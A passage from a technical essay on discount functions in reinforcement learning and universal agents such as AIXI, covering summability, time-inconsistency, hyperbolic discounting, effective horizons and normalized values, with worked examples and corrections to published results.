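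The gap is in the proof that a policy's value is continuous. The 2011 proof takes two policies that agree up to step t, bounds the difference between their values by the sum of their remaining rewards, and lets t go to infinity. But two different policies must differ at some fixed step, so at least one of them must change as t grows. The 2011 condition applies only to the remaining reward of a fixed policy. For example, stopping at step k agrees with waiting forever for the first k − 1 steps. Waiting forever is worth 0, but as k goes through 10, 100 and 1000, the stopping policy gets closer to it while its value rises from 2.26 to 4.60 and 6.91. The value is therefore discontinuous at waiting forever, and the compactness argument for an optimal policy fails. The journal proof uses a single bound that holds for all policies, so it remains valid when the policies change with t.

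Lattimore and Hutter do not comment on the correction, but they also changed their reason for the assumption. In 2011 they called it necessary for the value function to exist, and in the journal version, necessary for an optimal policy to exist. The 2011 condition achieves its stated purpose because it makes every policy's value finite. The journal version also adjusts the bound on losses from inconsistent discounting, which now requires a single step after which rewards are negligible under every policy.

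Calling the journal condition "necessary" is still too strong, because some environments violate it and have an optimal policy anyway. Suppose that stopping at step k gives a reward of 1 on each step from k + 1 to 2k and no other reward. Under harmonic weights, the value of stopping at step k rises toward ln 2 as k grows but never reaches it, so the remaining rewards do not vanish uniformly and no stopping time is best. Stopping at step 100 is nevertheless worth 0.691, which is within 0.003 of the upper bound. If the agent can also end the task at step 1 for an immediate reward of 1, doing so is optimal because 1 is greater than ln 2. An environment that violates the condition may therefore have an optimal policy, only approximately optimal ones, or neither.

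### Two separate faults in hyperbolic discounting

The usual hyperbolic discount, 1/(1 + κd) for a delay of d steps, is neither summable nor time-consistent. With κ = 1, its weights seen from step 1 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, so all the failures above apply. The two faults are independent, as a short example with a gym membership shows.

The example comes from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a study of what an agent's behavior can reveal about its rewards. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that gives 30. At either of the first two steps, the agent can go home instead for a reward of 0. With κ = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, the rest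 of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home.

One obvious change is to raise the denominator to a power slightly above 1, such as 1.1, which makes the weights summable. Another is to fix the original weights to calendar steps, which makes the agent time-consistent.

| Weights | Total | Whole plan, at step 1 | Exercising, at step 2 | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1+d), sliding | infinite | 1.00 | −1.00 | buys, then goes home |
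| 1/(1+d)^1.1, sliding | 10.58 | 0.50 | −2.00 | buys, then goes home |
| 1/k, calendar | infinite | 1.00 | 2.00 | buys and exercises |
| 1/k^1.1, calendar | 10.58 | 0.50 | 1.50 | buys and exercises |

The summable sliding agent still pays for a membership it never uses. The calendar agent with weights 1/k carries out its plan, but it would also wait forever in the stopping environment. Only the last agent in the table avoids both problems.

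Restricting the environment can also make values finite without ensuring that the agent keeps to its plan. Skalse and Abate do not require summable weights, because that would exclude the hyperbolic discount they want to study. Most of their results instead assume that every policy reaches an end state within a fixed number of steps, which makes all values finite. The gym task meets this condition because it lasts at most three steps, but the agent still abandons its plan. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) also reports that hyperbolic discounting can make a simulated agent procrastinate. A simulation ends after finitely many steps, so an infinite total cannot explain the delay.

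Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, address inconsistency and infinite total weight separately. Their agent keeps judging plans by the weights it had at the start, which makes it consistent but means that its best action can depend on the time step as well as the state. For general discounts, they first assume a known, finite horizon. This keeps the total weight finite, but they give a different reason for assuming it. Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1, the ratio of each weight to the one before it rises from 1/2 to 10/11 within ten steps and then approaches 1, so the standard proof that repeated value updates converge over an infinite horizon no longer works. Summability alone would not solve this problem, because the ratio for the quadratic weights, k/(k + 2), also approaches 1 even though their total is finite.

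## Ways to restore a finite value and what each costs

A designer can give an agent with harmonic weights finite values by changing the weights, limiting how far ahead the agent plans, excluding some environments, or replacing the weighted total with an average. The ranking of policies can depend on which method the designer chooses.

Suppose a steady policy earns 0.1 at every step, while a late policy earns nothing for 1,000 steps and then 1 at every step. Both have infinite value under the weights 1/k. The table shows their values from step 1 under each method of restoring a finite value.

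| Repair | Steady policy | Late policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights k^(−1.1) | 1.06 | 5.01 | late |
| Weights k^(−2) | 0.16 | 0.001 | steady |
| Mixture of geometric weights, capped at 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.000004 | steady |
| Weights 1/k, looking 100 steps ahead | 0.52 | 0 | steady |
| Only environments with total reward of at most 1 | excluded | excluded | none |
| Weighted average under 1/k | 0.1 | 1 | late |

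### Steeper weights

Raising the hyperbolic exponent slightly above 1 makes the sum of the weights finite, but, as the gym example showed, an agent that restarts the discount sequence at each step remains time-inconsistent. Assigning a fixed weight k^(−β), with β > 1, to each calendar step k makes the sum finite and the agent time-consistent.

Lattimore and Hutter like power weights because the agent stays consistent and the designer need not choose a planning horizon in advance. They also point to an advantage in learning when an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs. With geometric weights, the benefits of further exploration eventually come too late to make up for the reward given up by exploring, so the agent may settle on the worse machine and keep losing the same expected amount per step. Under certain conditions, a discount that gives more weight to the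 distant future makes the average loss per step shrink to zero.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the exponent, and the choice can decide which policy is best. In the example above, the late policy is better when β is below about 1.31, and the steady policy is better when β is above it. There is also no smallest exponent above 1 to use as a natural default.

An exponent β very close to 1 keeps the weights similar to 1/k but puts most of the value out of reach of any step-by-step calculation. With β = 1.01, the total weight is about 100.6, and half of it lies more than 7 × 10^29 steps ahead.

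### A capped mixture of geometric discounts

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built an agent that discounts roughly hyperbolically but learns with standard methods. Those methods use the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. In this form, the equation holds only for geometric discounting. Fedus and colleagues therefore write the hyperbolic weight for a delay of d steps as an average of geometric weights:

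1/(1 + d) = ∫ γ^d dγ, with γ running from 0 to 1.

For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is the average of the geometric values over all γ. The agent learns geometric values for several discount factors and adds them up with suitable weights.

This does not make the hyperbolic value finite. A constant reward of 1 has the geometric value 1/(1 − γ), which is finite for every γ below 1, but its integral up to 1 is infinite. If the integral stops at a cap c, the result is −ln(1 − c):

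| Cap c | Value of a constant reward of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 |

Each additional 9 in the cap adds another 2.30, so the cap determines the answer.

Fedus and colleagues cap γ because learning can become unstable when it is close to 1. They acknowledge in a footnote that hyperbolic values can be infinite even when rewards are bounded, and they avoid this by considering only tasks that end. In 2026, Moghimi, Coache and Ku likewise relied on a finite horizon for general discounts.

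For an agent that runs forever, the cap changes the discount from 1/(1 + d) to c^(d+1)/(1 + d). The added geometric factor makes the hyperbolic discount summable, but it dominates at long delays. For Atari games, Fedus and colleagues use a cap of 0.99 and a hyperbolic coefficient κ of 0.01. At a delay of 500 steps, the intended weight is 1/6 of the immediate weight, but the cap reduces it to about 1/900, even if the integral is computed exactly.

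The capped discount is also still time-inconsistent. With κ = 1 and a cap of 0.99, the gym plan is worth 0.87 at the start, but one step later the rest of it is worth −1.14. Schultheis and colleagues raise the related objection that the method produces a fixed policy, so it cannot model preferences that reverse over time.

Fedus and colleagues tested the approximation in a task called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end. In each episode, the agent faces a constant but unknown risk of dying at each step, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. Averaging over that risk gives path i a true value of i/(1 + 0.05i²). The mixture estimated these values with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the best single discount factor had an error of 0.566. Lowering the cap from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the mixture's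 error to 0.233, and lowering it to 0.9 raised the error to 2.281.

The mixture's advantage depends on knowing how the risk varies. When the agent assumed half the true coefficient, its error was 0.814, larger than the best single factor's. When the risk came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic discount had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.266 for a single factor of 0.975.

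On Atari, the hyperbolic agent outperformed Rainbow, a strong standard agent, in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned values for all the discount factors and acted on only one of them did nearly as well, so the results do not show that choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting helps. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from learning over several horizons at once.

The averaging formula holds for one fixed policy, but standard Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy for each discount factor. When the agent makes a series of choices, those policies can differ, and the average of their values can then exceed the hyperbolic value of any single policy. This problem doesn't arise in Pathworld because the agent chooses only once.

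### Looking only N steps ahead

An agent can keep its calendar weights but count only the next N rewards, including the current one. At step k, it plans for steps k to k + N − 1, and it moves this window forward by one at each new step. Every plan then has a finite value, even under harmonic weights, but the agent may lose value by repeatedly changing its plan.

Let F_k be the expected weighted reward from step 1 through step k + N − 1 if the agent behaves as usual until step k and then carries out the plan it makes at that step. A bound on the loss follows in three steps.

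1. F_1 is the most that any policy can earn over the first N steps.
2. F_{k+1} is at least F_k. At step k + 1, the agent could continue its previous plan, and the reward that has just come into view cannot be negative. It changes plans only if the new one is at least as good.
3. Therefore F_N is at least F_1. The agent's actual behavior matches the plan made at step N through step N itself. The rest of F_N comes from planned rewards at steps N + 1 to 2N − 1, which contribute at most the weights on those steps.

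Over the first N steps, the agent therefore loses at most

γ_{N+1} + γ_{N+2} + … + γ_{2N−1}

compared with the best policy for those steps.

Lattimore and Hutter derive this result from their general bound for inconsistent discounting, using the fact that the agent's lists of weights at steps k and k + 1 differ only in the weight on step k + N. They state the range as N to 2N − 2, although their formula for the differences gives N + 1 to 2N − 1. With decreasing weights, their stated bound is slightly larger and therefore still valid.

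For N = 100, the bound is about 0.005 under quadratic weights and 0.69 under harmonic weights. Raising N to 10,000 lowers the quadratic bound to 0.00005, but the harmonic bound stays at about 0.69 because it approaches ln 2 as N grows.

For summable weights, the same argument also bounds the agent's loss over the whole future. As k grows, F_k approaches the agent's full value, which is therefore at least F_1. The best infinite plan can exceed F_1 by at most Γ_{N+1}, so the agent's total loss is at most Γ_{N+1}, or about 0.01 for quadratic weights and N = 100. Under harmonic weights, Γ_{N+1} is infinite, so this bound doesn't limit the loss.

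In the stopping environment, where stopping at step k pays 1 on each of steps k + 1 to k², the agent's stopping time depends on N, the number of steps it looks ahead. An agent with harmonic weights and unlimited foresight waits forever. With N = 100, it stops at step 10 and earns a weighted return of 2.26, because the extra rewards from waiting longer lie mostly beyond the horizon. With N = 10,000, it stops at step 100 and earns 4.60. Each finite-horizon agent behaves sensibly, but the stopping step keeps getting later as N increases, and in the limit the agent again waits forever.

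Large changes in the weights can be much more harmful than a moving cutoff. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that always ignores the current reward and values only later ones. It keeps postponing a payoff and loses everything it had planned to earn. This loss nearly equals their general bound.

Fixing the cutoff at a calendar step m avoids these changes of plan, but it creates a problem for universal agents such as AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for any finite lifetime m, some universal prior makes every policy optimal. They construct a reference computer that scrambles the agent's first m actions with uniformly random bits. The agent therefore expects its actions to have no effect on what it observes or earns during those steps, and later rewards have no weight. Leike and Hutter call the construction unnatural because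 the computer's shortest program is longer than m. The computer also depends on m, and the result fails if the lifetime increases while the computer stays the same.

### What a finite search depth hides

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting on an agent that knew its environment. The agent could search only 10 steps ahead with geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and 7 with power discounting. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move forward for no immediate reward. Six forward moves in a row earned 1,000.

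Over 200 steps, always moving forward earns 33,000, while always taking the small reward earned the agent 792. Lamont and colleagues report the following behavior:

- With geometric discounting, the agent took the small rewards for factors up to 0.4, behaved erratically at 0.5, and always moved forward from 0.6 up.
- With hyperbolic discounting, the agent took the small rewards for κ up to 1.8 and moved forward for larger values. At κ = 1.8, it planned at every step to take one more small reward and then go for the large one, so it never went.
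- With power weights k^(−1.01), the agent took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally moved forward all the time. It earned 15,412.

The finite search depth hides divergence here. Lamont and colleagues tested geometric discounting with a factor of 1.0 and hyperbolic discounting with an exponent of 1, neither of which is summable. Over an infinite future, earning 4 at every step and earning 1,000 every six steps both have infinite value. With a factor of 1.0 and a search depth of ten steps, the agent compares 40 with 1,000 and picks the better policy. Limiting the depth is harmless in this environment because the rewards follow a short cycle, so this environment could not reveal the problem that appears in the stopping environment as the search gets deeper.

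The reported switches between small and large rewards do not follow from the stated weights. With power weights, the reward of 1,000 at step 6 is worth about 164 from the start, while seven rewards of 4 are worth about 10, so the agent should move forward from step 1 rather than wait 100 steps. In the hyperbolic formula, a larger κ makes an agent less patient, but Lamont and colleagues found the opposite. Even at κ = 3, the largest value they tried, the large reward is worth 62.5 and ten small ones about 7.2, so every hyperbolic agent they tested should have moved forward. Something else in the search or the program must have produced the switches, so these runs are weak evidence about the discount's effect.

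### Environments that carry their own time preference

One can also exclude the environments that cause problems rather than change the weights. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does this for non-summable weights by requiring the expected remaining reward to vanish at a common rate for all policies. Legg and Hutter went further and removed the discount.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, wanted a single score for how well an agent performs across all computable environments. A geometric discount would give a different score for every γ. It would also fix how far ahead the agent looks, and some tasks require a longer view than any fixed horizon allows. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), their longer treatment, gives the example that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter considered the weights 1/k², which avoid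 a fixed horizon, but preferred a simpler solution.

Legg and Hutter observe that a discount makes the total reward finite and determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones. The environment can do both instead if its total reward is never allowed to exceed 1. The value of a policy is then its expected total reward, without any weights.

An example from *Universal Intelligence* shows how an environment's rewards can build in a time preference. One agent earns 0.9 at every step. Another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 at every step. The explorer's undiscounted total catches up at step 640. The new rule excludes both reward streams because their totals grow without limit, so the environment must scale the rewards down. If it divides the reward at step k by k(k + 1), the first agent gets a total of 0.9 and the explorer gets 0.21. If it instead divides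 each of the first 1,000 rewards by 1,000 and gives none afterward, the first agent again gets 0.9 but the explorer gets 0.936, so the choice of scaling determines which agent ranks higher.

Any summable calendar discount can be built into the environment in this way, after scaling its weights to sum to 1. The environment's rewards can also represent preferences that no summable discount can. For example, the environment can give a single reward of 1 for winning a game, no matter when the agent wins. Reproducing this by weighting rewards of at most 1 would require every weight to be at least 1, so the weights could not have a finite sum.

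Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant, but point out that an explicit discount lets the person in charge of the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is. Without one, that person has to change the rewards.

One might also object that nothing in the universe need limit total reward. Legg and Hutter reply that rewards for particular agents are not part of the universe but an interpretation of what happens in it, and that a separate goal system could provide this interpretation and enforce the limit. This answers the objection but weakens the claim that no outside choice is necessary. Whoever designs the goal system must decide how to divide a limited amount of reward over time, which amounts to choosing a discount.

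The simplest way to enforce the limit, stopping rewards once their total reaches 1, fails to distinguish between policies that reach it. A policy that receives 0.9 per step gets 0.9 and then 0.1, while one that receives 0.1 per step gets 0.1 ten times. Both total 1, so the policies are tied again, as they were under harmonic weights. To avoid this, the goal system has to scale the rewards instead of cutting them off.

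*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the theoretical score into a runnable test, notes that there is also no practical way to know whether a given program will stay within the limit. Geometric discounting would solve this problem, but it gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has probably learned the most. The test therefore uses undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length.

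An environment that satisfies the limit may still have no optimal policy. In Hutter's example, the agent receives a single reward that gets closer to 1 the longer it waits. Legg and Hutter do not need an optimal policy because they want to score given agents rather than find the best one. For an agent that tries to maximize its value, the stronger condition of a common vanishing rate guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

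Other work on the same measure restricts the environments differently. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) allows negative rewards and mentions the option of keeping the nth reward between −2^(−n) and 2^(−n). This guarantees the common rate, since the rewards after step n can add up to at most 2^(−n) in absolute value, but it leaves less than 0.1% of the possible reward after ten steps. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) keeps the environments in which every agent's value is defined and leaves any discounting to those environments.

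The overall score also depends on the weight given to each environment. Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, and the length of a description depends on the choice of reference computer. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, which gets the highest possible score under its own prior, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another. They use a discounted version of the measure, but the score still depends on the reference computer when time preference is moved into the environments.

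### Dividing before taking the limit

The last repair keeps the weights 1/k and divides the running total by the weight used so far. After m steps, this gives the weighted average

L_m = (r_1 + r_2/2 + … + r_m/m) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

If L_m approaches a limit, that limit is called the logarithmic average of the rewards, because the denominator grows like ln m. It always lies between 0 and 1, and constant rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have averages of 0.9 and 0.1. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the average, so the rescaling that destroyed rankings under harmonic totals preserves them here.

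The drawback is that no finite stretch of rewards affects the limiting value. The first ten rewards carry 20% of the total weight after a million steps and 10% after 10^12 steps, and their share tends to zero. The same happens with any non-summable weights, because the weight on the first ten steps is fixed while the denominator grows without bound. With summable weights, the denominator approaches the finite limit Γ_1, so early rewards keep a positive share.

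The agent therefore still loses nothing by delaying reward, as under harmonic totals. In the stopping environment, every policy has value 0, including the one that never stops, because each stopping time gives reward for only finitely many steps.

The logarithmic average agrees with the plain average whenever the plain average exists. To see this, let A_k be the plain average of the first k rewards. The reward at step k is then kA_k − (k − 1)A_{k−1}. Substituting this into the numerator of L_m and collecting terms gives

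r_1 + r_2/2 + … + r_m/m = A_1/2 + A_2/3 + … + A_{m−1}/m + A_m.

The coefficients on the right are 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/m and 1, which add up to the denominator of L_m, so the logarithmic average is a weighted average of the plain averages. If A_k approaches some number a, then all but finitely many of the plain averages are close to a, and the share of the weight on the rest goes to zero as m grows. So L_m also approaches a.

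The logarithmic average can exist when the plain average does not. In the alternating-block stream, exactly one of policies A and B earns 1 at each step, so their weighted totals add up to the denominator of L_m. The two totals never differ by more than 1, so each policy's logarithmic average approaches 1/2. Between steps 524,287 and 1,048,575, A's plain average falls from 0.667 to 0.333, while its logarithmic average falls only from 0.533 to 0.507.

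The logarithmic average can also fail to converge if the blocks are longer. Suppose the first block ends at step 2, each later block ends at the square of the previous endpoint (4, 16, 256, 65,536, ...), and a policy earns 1 in every other block. Its logarithmic average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Averaging with weights 1/(k ln k) would give a limit of 1/2 here, but still longer blocks would keep that average from converging too. Since no divergent series grows most slowly, this sequence of repairs never ends.

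## Dividing by the tail sum

The logarithmic average divides by the sum of the weights so far. If the weights are summable, one can instead divide by the sum of the remaining weights, which keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards however old the agent is.

### A weighted average of future rewards

The normalized value of a policy from step t is its unnormalized value divided by the tail sum:

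V_t = U_t/Γ_t = E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + …]/Γ_t.

The reward at step k has the coefficient γ_k/Γ_t. These coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1 from step t onward, so V_t is a weighted average of the expected future rewards and lies between 0 and 1. If all future rewards lie between 0.3 and 0.6, so does V_t.

The unnormalized value lacks this property. Under the quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)), a policy that earns 0.7 at every step has a constant normalized value of 0.7, but its unnormalized value, U_t = 0.7/t, falls from 0.7 at step 1 to 0.007 at step 100.

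With geometric weights, Γ_t = γ^t/(1 − γ), and the factor γ^t cancels:

V_t = (1 − γ) E[r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …].

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, include the factor 1 − γ in their definition of returns and explain it as the inverse of the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …. Many textbooks omit this factor. Without it, a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 20 instead of 1 when γ = 0.95.

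### The recursion

For a single reward stream, splitting off the first term of the sum gives

Γ_t V_t = γ_t r_t + Γ_{t+1} V_{t+1}.

The step share w_t = γ_t/Γ_t is the fraction of the remaining weight that falls on the current reward. Since Γ_{t+1} = Γ_t − γ_t, the ratio Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t equals 1 − w_t. Dividing by Γ_t therefore gives

V_t = w_t r_t + (1 − w_t) V_{t+1}.

In a random environment, the right-hand side becomes an expectation over the current reward and the next history, which gives the Bellman equation for general discounts. For geometric weights, w_t is always 1 − γ, and the right-hand side takes the familiar form (1 − γ)r_t + γV_{t+1}.

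Hutter writes the recursion as V_t = V_{t+1} + w_t(r_t − V_{t+1}), so V_t lies a fraction w_t of the way from V_{t+1} to the reward r_t.

Suppose a policy earns 0.9, 0.1 and 1 at the first three steps and 0.6 at every later step. Under quadratic weights, w_t = 1/(t + 1), and the values follow by working backward:

- V_4 = 0.6, because all remaining rewards are 0.6
- V_3 = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.6 = 0.70
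- V_2 = 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.50
- V_1 = 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.50 = 0.70

The direct sum agrees: 0.9/2 + 0.1/6 + 1/12 + 0.6/4 = 0.70.

### Why the recursion has only one bounded solution

The example had a known value to start from. In general, the recursion expresses each value in terms of the next one and never ends, so it might have several solutions, but exactly one is bounded.

The proof uses the product of the factors 1 − w_k. Each factor equals Γ_{k+1}/Γ_k, so neighboring terms cancel:

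(1 − w_t)(1 − w_{t+1}) … (1 − w_n) = Γ_{n+1}/Γ_t.

This goes to zero as n grows, because the tail sums of a summable sequence go to zero. Now suppose that x_t is another solution for the same rewards, and let D_t = x_t − V_t. The rewards cancel, which leaves D_t = (1 − w_t)D_{t+1}. Repeating this up to step n gives

D_t = (Γ_{n+1}/Γ_t) D_{n+1}.

If the differences are all at most B in size, then |D_t| is at most BΓ_{n+1}/Γ_t for every n. Since Γ_{n+1} tends to 0 as n grows, D_t = 0 and the two solutions are the same. In a random environment, the same argument works with the largest possible difference at each step. It also works for the optimal value, where the agent takes the best action at each step, because the maxima of two functions differ by at most the largest difference between them.

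The boundedness condition is needed because, for any constant c, the sequence V_t + c/Γ_t also satisfies the recursion. For example, under quadratic weights with all rewards equal to 0, x_t = t is a solution, although the true value is 0 at every step. In the unnormalized recursion, the extra term adds the same constant to every U_t. Boundedness would not exclude this solution, so one would have to require that U_t go to zero.

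Under quadratic weights, the factors t/(t + 1) approach 1, which is the difficulty that led Moghimi, Coache and Ku to assume a finite horizon. The product of these factors still goes to zero, but more slowly for an agent at a later step. An agent at step 1 that starts from a wrong guess 99 steps ahead reduces the error to 1% of its original size. An agent at step 100 has to start 9,900 steps ahead for the same reduction.

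Approximate choices also need more care as the step shares shrink. Kim and Lee use the geometric recursion to bound a policy's total loss relative to the optimal policy. This loss is at most the gain from improving the current action alone, plus γ times the largest expected loss at the next step. If that gain never exceeds δ, the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), or 20δ for γ = 0.95.

Replacing γ by 1 − w_t extends the inequality to other discounts, but the resulting bound can be infinite. Under quadratic weights, the coefficients of the one-step gains in the total are 1, t/(t + 1), t/(t + 2), …, and their sum diverges. Small one-step gains can in fact accompany a large total loss. Suppose an agent can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at every step and always chooses 0. Correcting only the choice at step t would raise its normalized value by 1/(t + 1), which is below 0.001 from step 1,000 onward,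 yet the agent loses all the value it could have had. The acceptable error in a single choice must therefore shrink along with the step share.

### Building a discount from its step shares

One can also choose the step shares first and derive the weights from them. Take any numbers w_t strictly between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. Set Γ_1 = 1, and at each step let

γ_t = w_t Γ_t and Γ_{t+1} = (1 − w_t)Γ_t.

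After n steps, the weights handed out add up to 1 − Γ_{n+1}. Because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), the amount left satisfies

Γ_{n+1} = (1 − w_1) … (1 − w_n) ≤ e^(−(w_1 + … + w_n)),

which goes to zero when the shares have an infinite sum. The weights therefore add up to 1, and Γ_t is their tail sum.

Constant shares of 0.05 give geometric weights with factor 0.95, and shares of 1/(t + 1) give the quadratic weights. Shares of 2/(t + 2) give the weights 4/(t(t+1)(t+2)), which behave like a power discount with exponent 3. A designer can therefore choose directly how much the present counts at each age. To pass the summability test, the shares must have an infinite sum.

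If the shares have a finite sum, some weight is never assigned to any reward. A finite sum means that the shares from some step m onward add up to at most 1/2. The product of the factors 1 − w_k from step m to any later step is at least 1 minus the sum of those shares, so it never falls below 1/2. The weight left over therefore approaches a positive number.

For example, with shares of 1/(t + 1)², the product through step n is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which approaches 1/2, so half of the weight is never assigned. The rule still produces the weights 1/(2t(t + 1)), which are half the quadratic weights and have a finite sum. But their true step shares are 1/(t + 1), not the 1/(t + 1)² the designer chose.

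The uniqueness proof also fails for these shares. When all rewards are 0, the recursion still has the bounded solution x_t = t/(t + 1), which gives a value of 1/2 at step 1. The unassigned half of the weight multiplies the limit of x_t, which the rewards do not determine.

### Two readings as a random end date

Normalized value has two probabilistic interpretations. In the first, a random step T is drawn before the agent starts, independently of everything that happens later, with T = k having probability γ_k/Γ_1. The agent keeps only the reward from step T, and its expected reward is V_1.

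The probability that T ≥ t is Γ_t/Γ_1. Given that T ≥ t, T equals k with probability γ_k/Γ_t for each k ≥ t, so V_t is the expected reward at the random date T, given the history and T ≥ t. The step share w_t is the probability that T = t, given T ≥ t. The recursion follows because the agent keeps r_t with probability w_t and otherwise continues with an expected reward of V_{t+1}. When the step shares have a finite sum, there is a positive probability that the date never comes.

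In the second interpretation, the agent keeps every reward until it dies, and the weights describe its chance of survival. This works if the weights never increase. An agent alive at step 1 is still alive at step k with probability γ_k/γ_1. Its expected lifetime is the sum of these probabilities, Γ_1/γ_1, and its expected total reward is U_1/γ_1. Dividing the expected total reward by the expected lifetime gives V_1. More generally, for an agent alive at step t, V_t is the expected total reward over the rest of its life divided by the expected number of steps it has left.

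The expected number of remaining steps, including the current one, is Γ_t/γ_t = 1/w_t, which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon. It is 20 at every t for geometric weights with factor 0.95, and t + 1 for quadratic weights.

This ratio differs from the expected average reward per step of life. Suppose an agent with geometric survival probabilities earns 1 at step 1 and nothing afterward. Its expected total is 1 and its expected lifetime is 20, so V_1 = 0.05. But its average reward over a life of n steps is 1/n, which has an expected value of about 0.16 because short lives are common and have high averages.

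The two interpretations also give different risks. With quadratic weights, the first gives a 1/11 chance that the date is step 10, given that it has not passed. The second gives a 1 − γ_11/γ_10 = 1/6 chance that an agent alive at step 10 dies before step 11. With geometric weights, both risks are 1 − γ at every step, so they need not be distinguished in the usual explanation of discounting as mortality.

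The harmonic weights 1/k can be interpreted only as survival probabilities. No probability distribution over all steps can be proportional to 1/k, so no random date T has these weights as its distribution. An agent can survive to step k with probability 1/k, and it will then die eventually with probability 1. But its expected lifetime is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so the ratio used for normalized value is undefined.

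### How far ahead the weight reaches

Leike defines the effective horizon H_t(ε) as the smallest number of steps h for which Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t is at most ε. An agent at step t that considers only the next H_t(ε) rewards, including the current one, leaves out at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight. With ε = 1/2, this is the half-weight horizon.

| Step t | Γ_t, geometric 0.95 | w_t | Half-weight horizon | Γ_t, quadratic | w_t | Half-weight horizon |
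|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 14 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 11.97 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 100 |

The geometric tail sum shrinks by a factor of about 160 between steps 1 and 100, but its step share and horizon do not change. The quadratic agent is much more short-sighted than the geometric agent at step 1, but looks much further ahead at step 100. To cover all but 1% of the remaining weight, the geometric agent always needs 90 steps, while the quadratic agent at step t needs 99t steps.

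The half-weight horizon can be much longer than the quasi-horizon when the weights have a heavy tail. At step 100, the near-harmonic weights have a quasi-horizon of about 100 × ln 100 ≈ 460 steps, but half of their remaining weight lies more than roughly 10,000 steps ahead.

By Leike's truncation bound, the part of V_t beyond the effective horizon is between 0 and ε for every policy. Two consequences follow:

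- If one policy's truncated value exceeds another's by more than ε, its full value is also higher.
- A policy that maximizes the truncated value comes within ε of the best full value.

For example, at step 10 with quadratic weights, H_10(0.1) = 90, so an agent that considers only steps 10 to 99 loses at most 0.1 in value. Leike states that the truncation error is strictly less than ε, but it can equal ε. In this example, a constant reward of 1 gives a full value of 1 and a truncated value of exactly 0.9.

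Kim and Lee use such a truncation in their universal agent, AIQI, which predicts its own future returns instead of modeling the environment. AIQI can learn from a return only after seeing all its rewards, so the return must cover finitely many steps. Because normalized returns lie between 0 and 1, AIQI can also round them down to one of M evenly spaced levels. Truncation and rounding together change a return by less than ε + 1/M. With γ = 0.95, a horizon of 90 steps and 100 levels, the error is below 0.02. Rounding is optional under geometric discounting, but Kim and Lee point out that under some general discounts a return over finitely many steps can take infinitely many values.

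Whether the effective horizon stays bounded also affects what an agent must learn to predict. Leike proves that an agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value if the horizon is bounded and the agent's predictions become accurate over every fixed number of steps. In the proof, prediction errors within the horizon vanish, and rewards beyond it contribute little. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows without limit, so accuracy over any fixed number of steps is not enough for this proof. Leike then requires predictions of the whole future to become accurate. A Bayesian agent that gives the true environment positive prior probability meets this stronger condition along the histories its own policy produces, so its estimates converge under any summable discount.

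Leike also lists effective horizons for four discounts. The entries for fixed lifetimes, geometric weights and power weights are correct, but the entry for the subgeometric weights e^(−√t)/√t is missing a factor of 2. The tail sum of these weights is about 2e^(−√t), so the horizon h satisfies

e^(−√(t+h)) = ε e^(−√t), or √(t + h) = √t − ln ε.

Squaring both sides and subtracting t gives

h = −2√t ln ε + (ln ε)².

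Leike gives the first term as −√t ln ε. At t = 100 and ε = 1/2, the corrected formula gives a horizon of about 14.3 steps, and Leike's gives about 7.4. Roughly 70% of the weight remains after 7.4 steps. The horizon grows in proportion to √t under both formulas, so the conclusion that it is unbounded still holds.

### When no weight remains

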